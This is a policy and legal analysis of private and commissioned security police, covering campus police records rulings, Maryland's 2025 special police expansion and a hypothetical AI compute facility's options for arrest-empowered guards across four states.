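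Anna Schiffbauer, a student journalist at Otterbein University in Ohio, asked the campus police for records about people they had referred for criminal charges. The university replied that it was a private institution. In *State ex rel. Schiffbauer v. Banaszak* (2015), the Ohio Supreme Court ordered disclosure by four votes to three. A state statute allowed private colleges to set up police departments whose officers had the powers of city police. The majority held that such a department performed a government function and was therefore a public office, even though the university was not.

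The sports network ESPN asked the University of Notre Dame's police for reports on incidents involving student athletes. An appeals court sided with ESPN, but the Indiana Supreme Court reversed in *ESPN, Inc. v. University of Notre Dame Police Department* (2016). The court read the state's records law as covering government agencies. The university's trustees appointed the department's officers, and using police powers did not make the department a government agency. The justices thought the legislature should change the statute if that result was undesirable.

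Earlier in 2016, Indiana's legislature passed a bill that would have opened some private campus police records to the public, but Governor Mike Pence vetoed it because he thought it would disclose too little.

The Indiana ruling is a fair reading of the statute's wording, but the Ohio court better understood why the records matter. The public has an interest in an arrest report because an officer used the state's power to take away someone's freedom. That interest is the same whether a city or a university pays the officer.

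A company cannot assume that either ruling would decide its own case, because both turned on particular statutes. Legislatures can settle the question directly:

- North Carolina's public records law, in section 132-1.4 of its General Statutes, names company police agencies in its definition of a public law enforcement agency. The time, place and circumstances of an arrest are therefore public, along with the arrested person's name.
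- Texas brought private university police under its public information law in 2015, but only for records of their law enforcement work.

Even a good records law leaves a gap when an officer stops someone who is never charged. If an officer arrests someone and prosecutors file charges, the court file is normally public. But if the officer stops a visitor, searches his bag, keeps him for 40 minutes and lets him go, the only written record may be in the company's files, if one exists at all. The federal Clery Act reduces this problem at colleges, which must keep a public log of crimes reported to their police or security staff, but it does not apply to a company's warehouse or office park.

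### Boston withdraws the powers and Maryland extends them

Boston's police department had long licensed private guards as special officers, who could make arrests on the properties they protected. In December 2020, Massachusetts passed a police reform law that created a state commission to certify officers and set common standards. The city ended most special officers' powers the following year. Their employers could still post guards but generally had to call the public police for an arrest.

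Maryland's change began as a short bill, Senate Bill 455, that met almost no public opposition. The bill let a licensed security guard agency apply for special police officers to protect property that its clients owned or leased. It kept the 80-hour training requirement and added no rules on records, complaints or the handling of prisoners.

Every witness who took a position in the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) supported the bill. The Senate passed it 45 to 0 and the House of Delegates 140 to 0, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Security Guard Agencies* (2025).

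Governor Wes Moore vetoed the bill on May 16, 2025. In his letter, printed in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Vetoed Bills and Messages from the Governor of Maryland* (2025), he wrote that the power to appoint special police "should not be taken lightly". His main objection was that the state should thoroughly examine the whole appointment process before it "arbitrarily" expanded eligibility, and he did not claim that special police had behaved badly.

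The legislature overrode him on December 16, by 43 to 0 in the Senate and 131 to 0 in the House.

| | Boston, 2021 | Maryland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Police department licensed private guards as special officers | Businesses could seek commissions for officers on their own property |
| The change | City ended most special officers' powers | Licensed guard agencies can seek commissions to protect clients' property |
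| Background | State law of 2020 set common standards for police | Guard industry requested the bill |
| Training | State certification for police | Still 80 hours for most new special police |

Virginia took a middle course in 2015, when it kept nine existing private police departments but barred new ones unless the legislature approved them.

### The estimate of 10,000 applications

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025) estimated that Senate Bill 455 would bring about 10,000 new applications for special police commissions in its first fiscal year. The state then had about 2,600 licensed guard agencies and 27,000 certified guards, by the State Police's count. Legislative analysts assumed that about half of the agencies would apply, and built up the total from two groups:

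- about 5,250 guards who would seek a police commission instead of a guard certification;
- about 4,750 new officers whom agencies would hire as clients bought the new service.

After the first year, the analysts expected 5,250 new applications annually. They called this "one set of assumptions" and cited no survey or earlier expansion to support it. The estimate for the second group is especially speculative because it depends on how many clients would pay more for a guard who can make arrests. The figure also counts applications rather than commissions, and the governor can refuse an applicant.

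No official count of applications under the new law appears to be public yet. The estimate assumed a start on October 1, 2025, but the Maryland State Police opened their licensing portal to guard agencies in January 2026, which left agencies less than half of the fiscal year to apply. A first-year total well below 10,000 would therefore not prove that demand was weak.

A guard certification costs $15 and a special police commission costs $100, so the analysts expected the state to collect about $931,000 more in fees in the first year. They expected it to spend about $401,000 on changes to the portal, two new employees at the State Police to process applications, and one at the Secretary of State's office to issue commissions. The State Police had asked for a third employee, but the analysts thought two would be enough.

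None of the itemized spending was for investigating complaints or checking how officers used their powers. The state expected to make more than half a million dollars in the first year from expanding the program, enough to pay for several investigators.

### What happens after the arrest

Evan Avnet, president of the Maryland Investigators and Security Association, gave the strongest warning about the new law, Senate Bill 455. He said his group had requested the bill, and he testified for it in 2025. The next year, he asked legislators to approve a study of special police and to consider a separate bill on their training and procedures.

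His main complaint was that the override left the industry 30 days to prepare, instead of the roughly six months it would have had on the original schedule.

Suppose an agency's officer arrests a man for theft in a shopping center parking lot. The arrest may be perfectly lawful, but the officer now has to charge the man or hand him over to someone who can. Avnet identified several points at which this can go wrong:

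1. The agency may lack the identifier that police use in criminal justice databases, or may not be able to file charges through the state's electronic court system.
2. It may be unclear how the officer can process a criminal citation, which would let the man leave with a court date.
3. The officer may have nowhere to book him, and the local police may refuse to take custody.
4. If the man had drugs or a weapon, the officer must store them so that nobody can later claim that someone tampered with the evidence.

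The man remains in custody while the officer makes telephone calls, and releasing him later does not undo the time he spent in handcuffs. Avnet warned that a court could treat the delay as an unreasonable seizure, and that questioning the man during it could lead to a dispute over self-incrimination.

Avnet wanted longer training and mandatory written agreements between guard agencies and local police. He described his proposed bill as an emergency measure to keep special police from abusing people's rights. Industry representatives are rarely so blunt about the risks of a power their members have just won, which makes his testimony more persuasive.

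A company that plans to use these officers should settle custody arrangements before anyone makes an arrest. At a minimum, it needs written confirmation of which police station will accept a prisoner in the middle of the night.

### The study Maryland ordered afterward

In 2026 the legislature took up the examination Moore had asked for. House Bill 1152 passed both chambers, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Department of State Police* page. The bill directs the State Police to report on special police by December 1, 2026.

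Under the bill, the report must cover how the state commissions, trains and equips these officers, where they have power, and how a regulator can suspend or revoke their commissions. The State Police must also consider the number of special police in Maryland and surrounding states, complaints people have made, and the officers' effect on public safety, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). The report could provide the first useful figures since the expansion.

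Public police and the guard industry both supported the study. The Maryland Department of State Police acknowledged in its *Position on Proposed Legislation* (2026) that police, prosecutors and others had raised concerns about how much authority special officers have. Popkin, Mansfield and Jackson (2026), writing for the state's police chiefs and sheriffs, told legislators that the standards and oversight for these officers often vary by employer or location.

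Even basic points about authority are uncertain. The legislature's analysts treat active pursuit as a general exception to the property boundary, but the statute on these powers mentions it only for traffic. An officer should be able to know whether the exception applies before chasing a shoplifter off the property.

Legislators chose to expand the program before studying it. They could have delayed the law until the report was ready, so Moore's objection still looks sound.

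### Police shortages and faster response

Supporters of private commissions often cite a shortage of public police. If a shopping center can deal with its own trespassers, state troopers and county officers have fewer calls to answer. The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) estimates that the State Police had vacancy rates above 11.5 percent among both sworn officers and civilian staff in 2025. About 19 percent of current employees were eligible to retire.

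A private arrest may save public officers only part of the trip if one of them still has to collect the prisoner. A private employer may also worsen the shortage of public officers by hiring them away. Recent police officers can usually skip the 80-hour course, so they are the cheapest recruits for an agency that needs officers quickly.

The argument that special police can respond faster is stronger. The State Police pointed out that a special police officer is already on the site and knows it well. Such an officer knows things that a patrol officer sent from the other side of the county would not, such as which door sticks, which tenant has a restraining order against a former husband and where a trespasser slept last week.

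But an ordinary guard also knows the site and can reach the door just as quickly. The commission adds value only when someone must make an arrest before the police arrive. Data on how often that happens would help the debate more than general praise for visible patrols, so the State Police should include them in the report.

### A training floor, or too little training

Commissions can also raise standards, because a guard who moves up to one will know more law. A new certified guard in Maryland usually needs 12 hours of training, while a new special police officer usually needs 80 and must complete another 12 before each renewal.

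Before a licensing law took effect in January 2025, guards employed directly by a business were "most likely unlicensed and unregulated", according to state senator Jill Carter, quoted in The Baltimore Banner.

As part of the same case, Avnet told legislators that an agency must carry its own liability insurance in addition to the property owner's, according to WCBC Radio's *Senate Bill Helps Bring Extra Insurance Layer for Security* (2025). He specifically mentioned cover for assault and battery. A second policy could determine whether someone injured by an officer can collect on a judgment.

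Critics compare the 80 hours of training for Maryland's special police with the training of public police, because the commission gives special police a public officer's powers on the property. Avnet himself stressed that they can take away a person's freedom after 80 hours of training.

The critics have chosen the right comparison. Eighty hours is a short course for an officer who may have to decide in a few seconds whether he has probable cause, though it would be generous for a guard who watches a door and calls the police. A state that wants to keep the course short could narrow the power instead, for example by limiting arrests to trespass, theft and violence on the site and requiring the officer to hand over the prisoner promptly.

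### Private loyalty

Law professor Elizabeth Joh wrote in *The Paradox of Private Policing* (2004) that private police do much of the same work as public police, but the law mostly treats them as ordinary citizens. Their employers' interests also shape what they do. A store may prefer to recover its goods and ban a thief rather than spend a day in court, while the public might prefer prosecution.

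A commission removes part of the mismatch, since an officer who uses state authority is generally bound by the Constitution. But the company still has its own interests, and it can decide where he patrols, whom he watches and which offenses he ignores. If he finds evidence of a crime by a senior manager, he has to risk his job to keep his oath.

Supporters can answer that public police have loyalties too. A police chief may protect his own officers or do favors for a mayor. A company's officer also patrols a small area, and the owner can lose tenants or customers if the officer mistreats people. That risk restrains officers in a shopping center, where an offended visitor can shop elsewhere, but it did much less to protect a miner in a company house or a cleaner on strike at Tar Heel.

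The danger of misuse is greatest when the company has a dispute with the people its officers police, such as strikers, protesters, tenants facing eviction or employees who report wrongdoing. A state could forbid commissioned officers to act in their employer's labor disputes except to stop violence. It could also require the company to call public police whenever it is a party to the dispute and there is time to wait for them. Either rule would burden an honest employer very little.

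David Sklansky, a law professor, raised a different concern in *Private Police and Democracy* (2006). Public police are supposed to protect everyone. If wealthier people and businesses buy their own protection, they may become less willing to pay taxes for a force that serves their neighbors.

That concern also applies to unarmed guards and gated communities, so it is not a decisive argument against commissions. But it weakens the argument that police shortages justify them, because a company that can afford its own police will notice a county's shortage least and may be the slowest to complain about it.

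## What commissioned guards could do at an AI compute facility

A hypothetical AI compute facility sits on a fenced campus outside a small town. A public road runs through the middle, with the server halls on the north side and a warehouse and an electrical substation on the south. The company keeps guards at ten posts day and night: four gates, two lobbies, a loading dock, a control room and two patrols. A real site might need more or fewer posts.

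### Getting the guards commissioned

In Virginia, the company can ask the circuit court to commission its own guards, and the obstacles are mostly local. A police department or sheriff's office must first agree to investigate each guard's background. The guard's temporary registration letter then goes to the court. Under the Virginia Administrative Code, the state issues these letters for no more than 120 days at a time, so a company with dozens of guards should ask for a hearing date early. The company must also convince the judge that the site needs them, which will be harder if the sheriff says under oath that deputies can reach the site in five minutes.

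The road touches the campus on both sides, and the Code of Virginia lets a judge's order cover land "contiguous" to the company's property, so a lawyer could ask the judge to include that stretch. The sheriff and the prosecutor would have good reason to object, because the company's employees would then have police powers over passing drivers. A mutual aid agreement with the county would be a safer way to cover the road.

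In Maryland, the company or its licensed guard agency applies to the governor for the guards' commissions and should allow 90 business days, as the Maryland State Police advise. The legislature has ordered a study of special police, due in December 2026, so the rules could change soon after the company starts work.

A Maryland officer who escorts a pallet of servers across the road, from the warehouse to the halls, would probably keep his powers on the way, because state law covers movable property he is protecting. If he crosses without any property to protect, for example to relieve a colleague, he may have no special powers until he reaches the other gate.

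The main obstacle in North Carolina is that the General Assembly did not make computing companies eligible for certification. An AI compute company would have to hire an existing agency or try setting up a police subsidiary, which is untested. Neither a judge nor the sheriff has to approve, so local opposition matters less than in Virginia. The officers' powers would generally end at the road outside the facility.

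In Texas, the company would have to ask the sheriff to appoint its guards as reserve deputies, and either the sheriff or the county's commissioners court could block the plan. On an ordinary company shift, the guards would have special powers only if they already qualified as peace officers and the sheriff let them act as peace officers at all times.

If the campus were in Harris County, the company could skip all this and pay the sheriff for on-duty deputies.

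### Forty-two officers

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 officers working 40 hours each. Ten posts need 42 officers, or 47 if each officer is away five weeks a year for vacation, illness and training.

Training 42 officers takes far longer in North Carolina than in Virginia or Maryland. North Carolina's recruit course takes 868 hours over 22 weeks, according to a community college's course page (CCCC's *Basic Law Enforcement Training*). Welty's *Changes to Basic Law Enforcement Training* describes an older, 640-hour version, and a budget based on that figure would be more than a quarter too low.

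| For 42 new armed officers | Virginia | Maryland | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training per officer | 40 hours | 80 hours | 868 hours |
| Total training | 1,680 hours | 3,360 hours | 36,456 hours |
| Wages during training, at an assumed $30 an hour | $50,400 | $100,800 | $1,093,680 |
| Initial state fees | Up to $5,040 | $4,200 | Up to $4,450 |
| State fees over three years | Up to $14,280 | $4,200 | Up to $9,050 |

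The Virginia fees include up to $10 per officer that the State Police may charge for processing the court order. Drug tests and background investigations cost extra, as do fingerprints in Maryland. The North Carolina figures are for a company that sets up its own agency and gets the commissions in early July, just after the yearly expiry date. Maryland's 80 hours may not include all the firearms training that armed officers need.

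If the company gave each of its Virginia guards the 130 hours of training in the Code of Virginia instead of the 40 in the regulation, the total would rise to 5,460 hours.

In Texas, putting 42 people through the basic course for armed guards would take at least 1,260 hours in total. If each reserve deputy had to file his own bond, the bonds would have a combined face value of $84,000, though the company would pay only a fraction of that in premiums.

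In North Carolina, training the 42 officers would take as many hours as one person working full-time for about 17.5 years. If ten of them leave in a year, training their replacements would take another 8,680 hours. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to hire people who have recently worked as police, perhaps from the same small department it expects to respond to its calls.

### A protester inside the fence

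A woman stands on the shoulder of the road with a sign about the campus's water use. The guards at the gate have no reason to do anything. Even if she were breaking a law there, the county's deputies would normally handle it.

She then climbs the fence and sits down beside a cooling unit.

A commissioned officer can now arrest her for trespass in Maryland or North Carolina. A Virginia conservator can too if the judge gave him the power to arrest, as can a Texas reserve officer with full authority. After a lawful arrest, the officer can search her and the bag she is carrying. He may use reasonable force if she resists, but he has no grounds for deadly force.

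If she climbs back over the fence and runs down the road, a North Carolina officer can follow and arrest her there, and so can a Virginia conservator whose order allows close pursuit. It is unclear whether a Maryland officer can. A Texas reserve with full authority would not need a pursuit rule, because he would have the same powers on the road.

In this case, the commission matters most in North Carolina, where an ordinary guard could only ask her to leave, watch her and call the sheriff.

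That might still be the better response, because the company is a party to the dispute she is protesting and she is sitting still. An arrest by the company's own officer could lead to a lawsuit over whether he was enforcing the trespass law or punishing her for what was on her sign. Unless she is near something dangerous, an uncommissioned manager should ask her to leave, and the county's deputies should make any arrest.

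Opposition to data centers has occasionally turned violent. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center. Guards at a data center, commissioned or not, could have done nothing about that attack because it happened at the official's home.

Treating every protester as a possible gunman would also be a mistake. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a commentary by a writer with decades in policing and national security, warns police not to treat opposition as a threat merely because it concerns a sensitive facility. A company's officers need the same warning. Virginia's basic course for conservators spends only four hours on the federal and state constitutions, legal terms, liability and the courts,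 according to the Virginia Administrative Code's *Entry-level training*.

### An employee leaving with a storage device

At 11 p.m. an engineer leaves through the north lobby with a backpack. A scanner detects a tag on a storage device that belongs in a server hall. He has agreed in writing to bag checks, so a guard checks the backpack and finds the device.

The guard doesn't yet know whether this is theft. The engineer may have permission to move the device, or he may have broken a company rule without meaning to steal anything. If he says his manager approved it, the guard should call the manager.

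If the engineer insists on leaving before the manager answers, an ordinary guard in North Carolina may have to let him walk to his car. A commissioned officer can probably make him wait while someone checks, because reasonable suspicion should be enough for a brief stop. Being able to delay him for those few minutes is probably the commission's most valuable benefit in this incident.

The officer can arrest the engineer for theft once he has probable cause, for example because the manager denies approving the device's removal and it was hidden in a lunch box. Unlike an ordinary North Carolina guard, he can also act on a colleague's account of what the cameras recorded.

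If the engineer runs, the same rules on pursuit apply as for the protester. A Maryland officer would have a better argument for following the engineer, because the officer would be trying to recover property that the company asked him to protect. None of the officers could shoot the engineer just to stop him from taking the device away.

The case is harder if the engineer copied the model's weights onto his own device, because no company hardware is missing. Copying the files may still be a crime under computer or trade secret law, but a guard can't tell what is on the device by looking at it. He would need someone from the company's security staff to tell him quickly what the engineer copied and why he had no right to it. If the engineer sent the files over the network instead, the guard would have nobody to stop at the door.

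An arrest also makes the device evidence. The company may not expect this, and it will want the device back before anyone outside sees the weights. Police1 raises a similar conflict between preserving evidence and restoring a data center's service. The company should agree beforehand with the sheriff and the prosecutor on how they would store such a device and who could examine it. Its own officers may know little about handling evidence. Virginia's basic course has one hour on evidence, which includes the chain of custody, types of evidence and what courts will admit.

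### A drone over the server halls

Drones have already damaged data centers abroad. In March 2026 they hit Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government, and Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. Police1 cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian drone started a fire and halted operations at a data center in Sasovo, Russia, which housed two of Yandex's AI supercomputers.

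Both attacks happened during armed conflicts. A drone over a campus in Virginia is more likely to belong to a hobbyist, a protester or someone taking photographs than to an attacker. The guards may not be able to tell who is flying it, and they can do very little about it either way.

Federal agencies have had powers to counter malicious drones since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. A law firm's summary of the rules that followed in July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), describes two levels of certification:

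- Detection and warning covers finding, tracking and identifying a drone and warning its operator.
- Mitigation covers disrupting, taking over, disabling or destroying a drone, and requires separate certification through an FBI training center.

It is unsettled whether company police can get either certification. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* uses the definition of "law enforcement agency" in section 8606(c)(1) of the act, and its own definitions do not mention company police. Eligibility depends on that section and on how the Justice and Homeland Security departments apply it.

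North Carolina's company police have the best claim of the privately employed officers to belong to a "State, local, Tribal, and territorial" agency, because the attorney general has certified their police agency. But that agency is a private business, and the phrase most naturally refers to part of a government. ATF interpreted the machine-gun law in much the same way.

In Virginia and Maryland the claim is weaker still, because the officers usually belong to a company's security department or a guard firm, neither of which is a police agency. In Virginia, a judge's order cannot identify a conservator as a law-enforcement officer under the state's general definition.

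The company might instead try to bring its guards under the sheriff's authority. This would be difficult because the federal rule limits an agency's "personnel" to officers and employees and expressly excludes contractors. North Carolina's company police do not become a sheriff's officers or employees when they temporarily assist him, so they could have his power to arrest a burglar but still not count as his personnel when responding to a drone.

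A Texas reserve deputy has a better argument that he is an officer of the sheriff's agency. He would still need the certification, and the sheriff's office would have to adopt a policy, approve a plan for the operation and use equipment from a federal list.

An earlier version of the act suggests that Congress did not expect infrastructure owners to have these powers yet. The U.S. Senate's *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), introduced three days before the final act became law, called for the attorney general to report on whether state and local agencies could fully protect critical infrastructure from drones. If they could not, the attorney general would recommend how to extend the powers to its owners.

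The company should therefore assume that its guards do not qualify unless the Justice Department confirms in writing that they do. A guard who shoots down a drone without this authority may commit a federal crime, because section 32 of title 18 of the U.S. Code prohibits damaging aircraft and the act exempts only qualifying agencies.

Jamming the drone's signal could also violate Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, decided that state and local officers could have immunity from that section while using their new powers. The ruling also protects private parties who act for a federal agency that has counter-drone authority. This could help a facility that a federal agency has agreed to protect, but not one whose guards act only for the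 company.

Even the police may lose this protection. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC in August 2026 to reconsider, arguing that the agency could not create an exemption that Congress had left out of the act. The permission to use the radio spectrum also lasts only 180 days, so it will end in late December 2026 if that period began when the FCC released the order on July 2.

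The guards can still watch the drone with cameras, infrared or acoustic sensors, or radar, because the federal rule does not restrict equipment that does not need the act's legal relief, although radar may need an FCC license. They can also record the drone's path, move people indoors and look for the pilot. A commissioned officer can arrest the pilot for trespass if he is on the campus. If he is in a field half a mile away, the guards can only give the county's deputies a description, unless a mutual aid agreement covers the area.

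Even a certified deputy could disable a drone only if he had a current sign that this particular aircraft posed a risk, and he would have to use the least disruptive method that works. He could not consider activity that the First Amendment protects in making that decision. The company should find out now whether the sheriff has anyone with the certification, because it will be too late to train an officer after a drone appears.

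### An armed team at the fence

Suppose four men with rifles cut through the fence near the substation at 3 a.m. and move toward the road and the server halls beyond it. Ten officers are on duty across the campus. The nearest patrol has at most two people, armed with pistols and perhaps a shotgun.

A commissioned officer may fire if one of the men points a rifle at him or a technician, but an ordinary armed guard usually could too. Cutting a fence or damaging a transformer does not by itself justify deadly force by either the officer or the guard. The commission is also unlikely to get the officers machine guns.

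After the shooting stops, a commissioned officer can arrest a man who surrenders, search him and hold him until deputies arrive. Virginia requires a report to the state within 24 hours of any shot a conservator fires on duty outside training, so the company should make sure the report is filed.

The ten officers are unlikely to defeat four prepared attackers in a gunfight, and a good plan would not depend on their doing so. They can lock the halls, get people behind solid doors, delay the attackers and describe them to the public police. How well this works depends partly on how quickly the police arrive and what they know when they get there.

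A Police1 article raises the same concern. A company may have sites in several states and plenty of money, while the police agency that answers its emergency call has only a handful of officers, who may know little about the facility. The article suggests an exercise in which a threat coincides with an unexplained outage, so that the police, the fire department and the company have to work out who can authorize entry and who is in charge.

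Loudoun County, Virginia, has a large concentration of data centers. Its sheriff, Mike Chapman, told Police1 that he wants common safety protocols for companies and public agencies. He would test whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m., whether emergency access works, and how everyone will communicate if normal systems fail. He would then assign each gap to one person to fix by a deadline.

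A company with commissioned officers should also test whether local deputies can recognize them. Deputies who arrive in the dark will see several armed people and must decide quickly which ones are attackers. Virginia bans the word "police" from a conservator's uniform, so the uniform may not help much. The company should show deputies what its officers wear and agree with them on a way to identify each other.

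Cyber professionals cited in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) say the FBI has increased its outreach to data center owners about physical and digital threats. Experts also told a House subcommittee that the federal government should do more to recognize what an attack on a data center could do.

### Results for the four incidents

The table covers a Virginia conservator who has arrest authority and a Texas guard who is a reserve deputy with full authority at all times.

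| Incident | Detain? | Search? | Pursue beyond the property? | Shoot? | What the commission added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protester inside the fence | Yes, for trespass | Yes, after an arrest | North Carolina and Texas: yes. Virginia: if the order allows it. Maryland: unclear | No | In North Carolina, the power to hold a trespasser at all |
| Employee with a storage device | Yes, with probable cause; probably a brief stop on less | Yes, by consent or after an arrest | Same, with a better argument in Maryland | No, unless he threatens serious harm | Time to check his story, and arrest on a colleague's report |
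| Drone overhead | Only the pilot, if he commits an offense the officer can arrest for | The pilot, after an arrest | The pilot, under the same rules | Assume not | Probably no power over the drone itself |
| Armed team | Yes | Yes, after an arrest | Same as for the protester | Yes, against an immediate threat of death or serious injury | Arrest and pursuit, but little extra right to fire |

A commission is most useful against protesters and employees, the least dangerous threats in the table. It helps much less against a drone or an armed team, which could do far more damage in a few minutes. A company that mainly fears a military-style attack would do better to spend the money on stronger doors and joint exercises with the sheriff.

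### How many officers need a commission

Few of the 42 officers would ever use the power to arrest. Guards don't need it to watch screens in the control room or check badges at a gate.

The company could commission only the guards on the two patrols and keep one patrol on each side of the road. Each side would then have an officer, and neither officer would have to cross the road, where he may have no powers. Two posts need 8.4 officers, so the company would commission nine and fill the other posts with ordinary guards.

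In North Carolina, training nine new recruits would take 7,812 hours, 28,644 fewer than training the whole force. In Virginia, the company could give all nine the 130 hours in the statute for a total of 1,170 hours, less than it would take to put 42 people through the 40-hour course. It would have fewer officers with police powers, and each would be better trained.

The drawback of the smaller group is that a gate guard may have only a private person's powers when he has to deal with a thief, for example if one of the nine is sick and another is chasing someone. In North Carolina he could probably help a commissioned colleague who asked him to, but the colleague would have to be there or at least on the radio.

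### Who already sells this service

Allied Universal, a large security company, sells special police services. Its *Experience Unmatched Security with Our Special Police Services, Protecting Your Vital Interests* advertises licensed officers with arrest powers, and its *Data Center Security & Facility Services* markets guards and other services to data centers. A data center owner might therefore be able to hire special police and guards from one contractor in a state that lets contractors' officers hold commissions, such as Maryland.

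It is unclear whether any AI company or data center operator has done this or obtained commissions for its own guards. Virginia would be a good place to look, because each appointment there is made by a court order that names the applicant and the property. The circuit court clerk in Loudoun County would be the obvious person to ask first.
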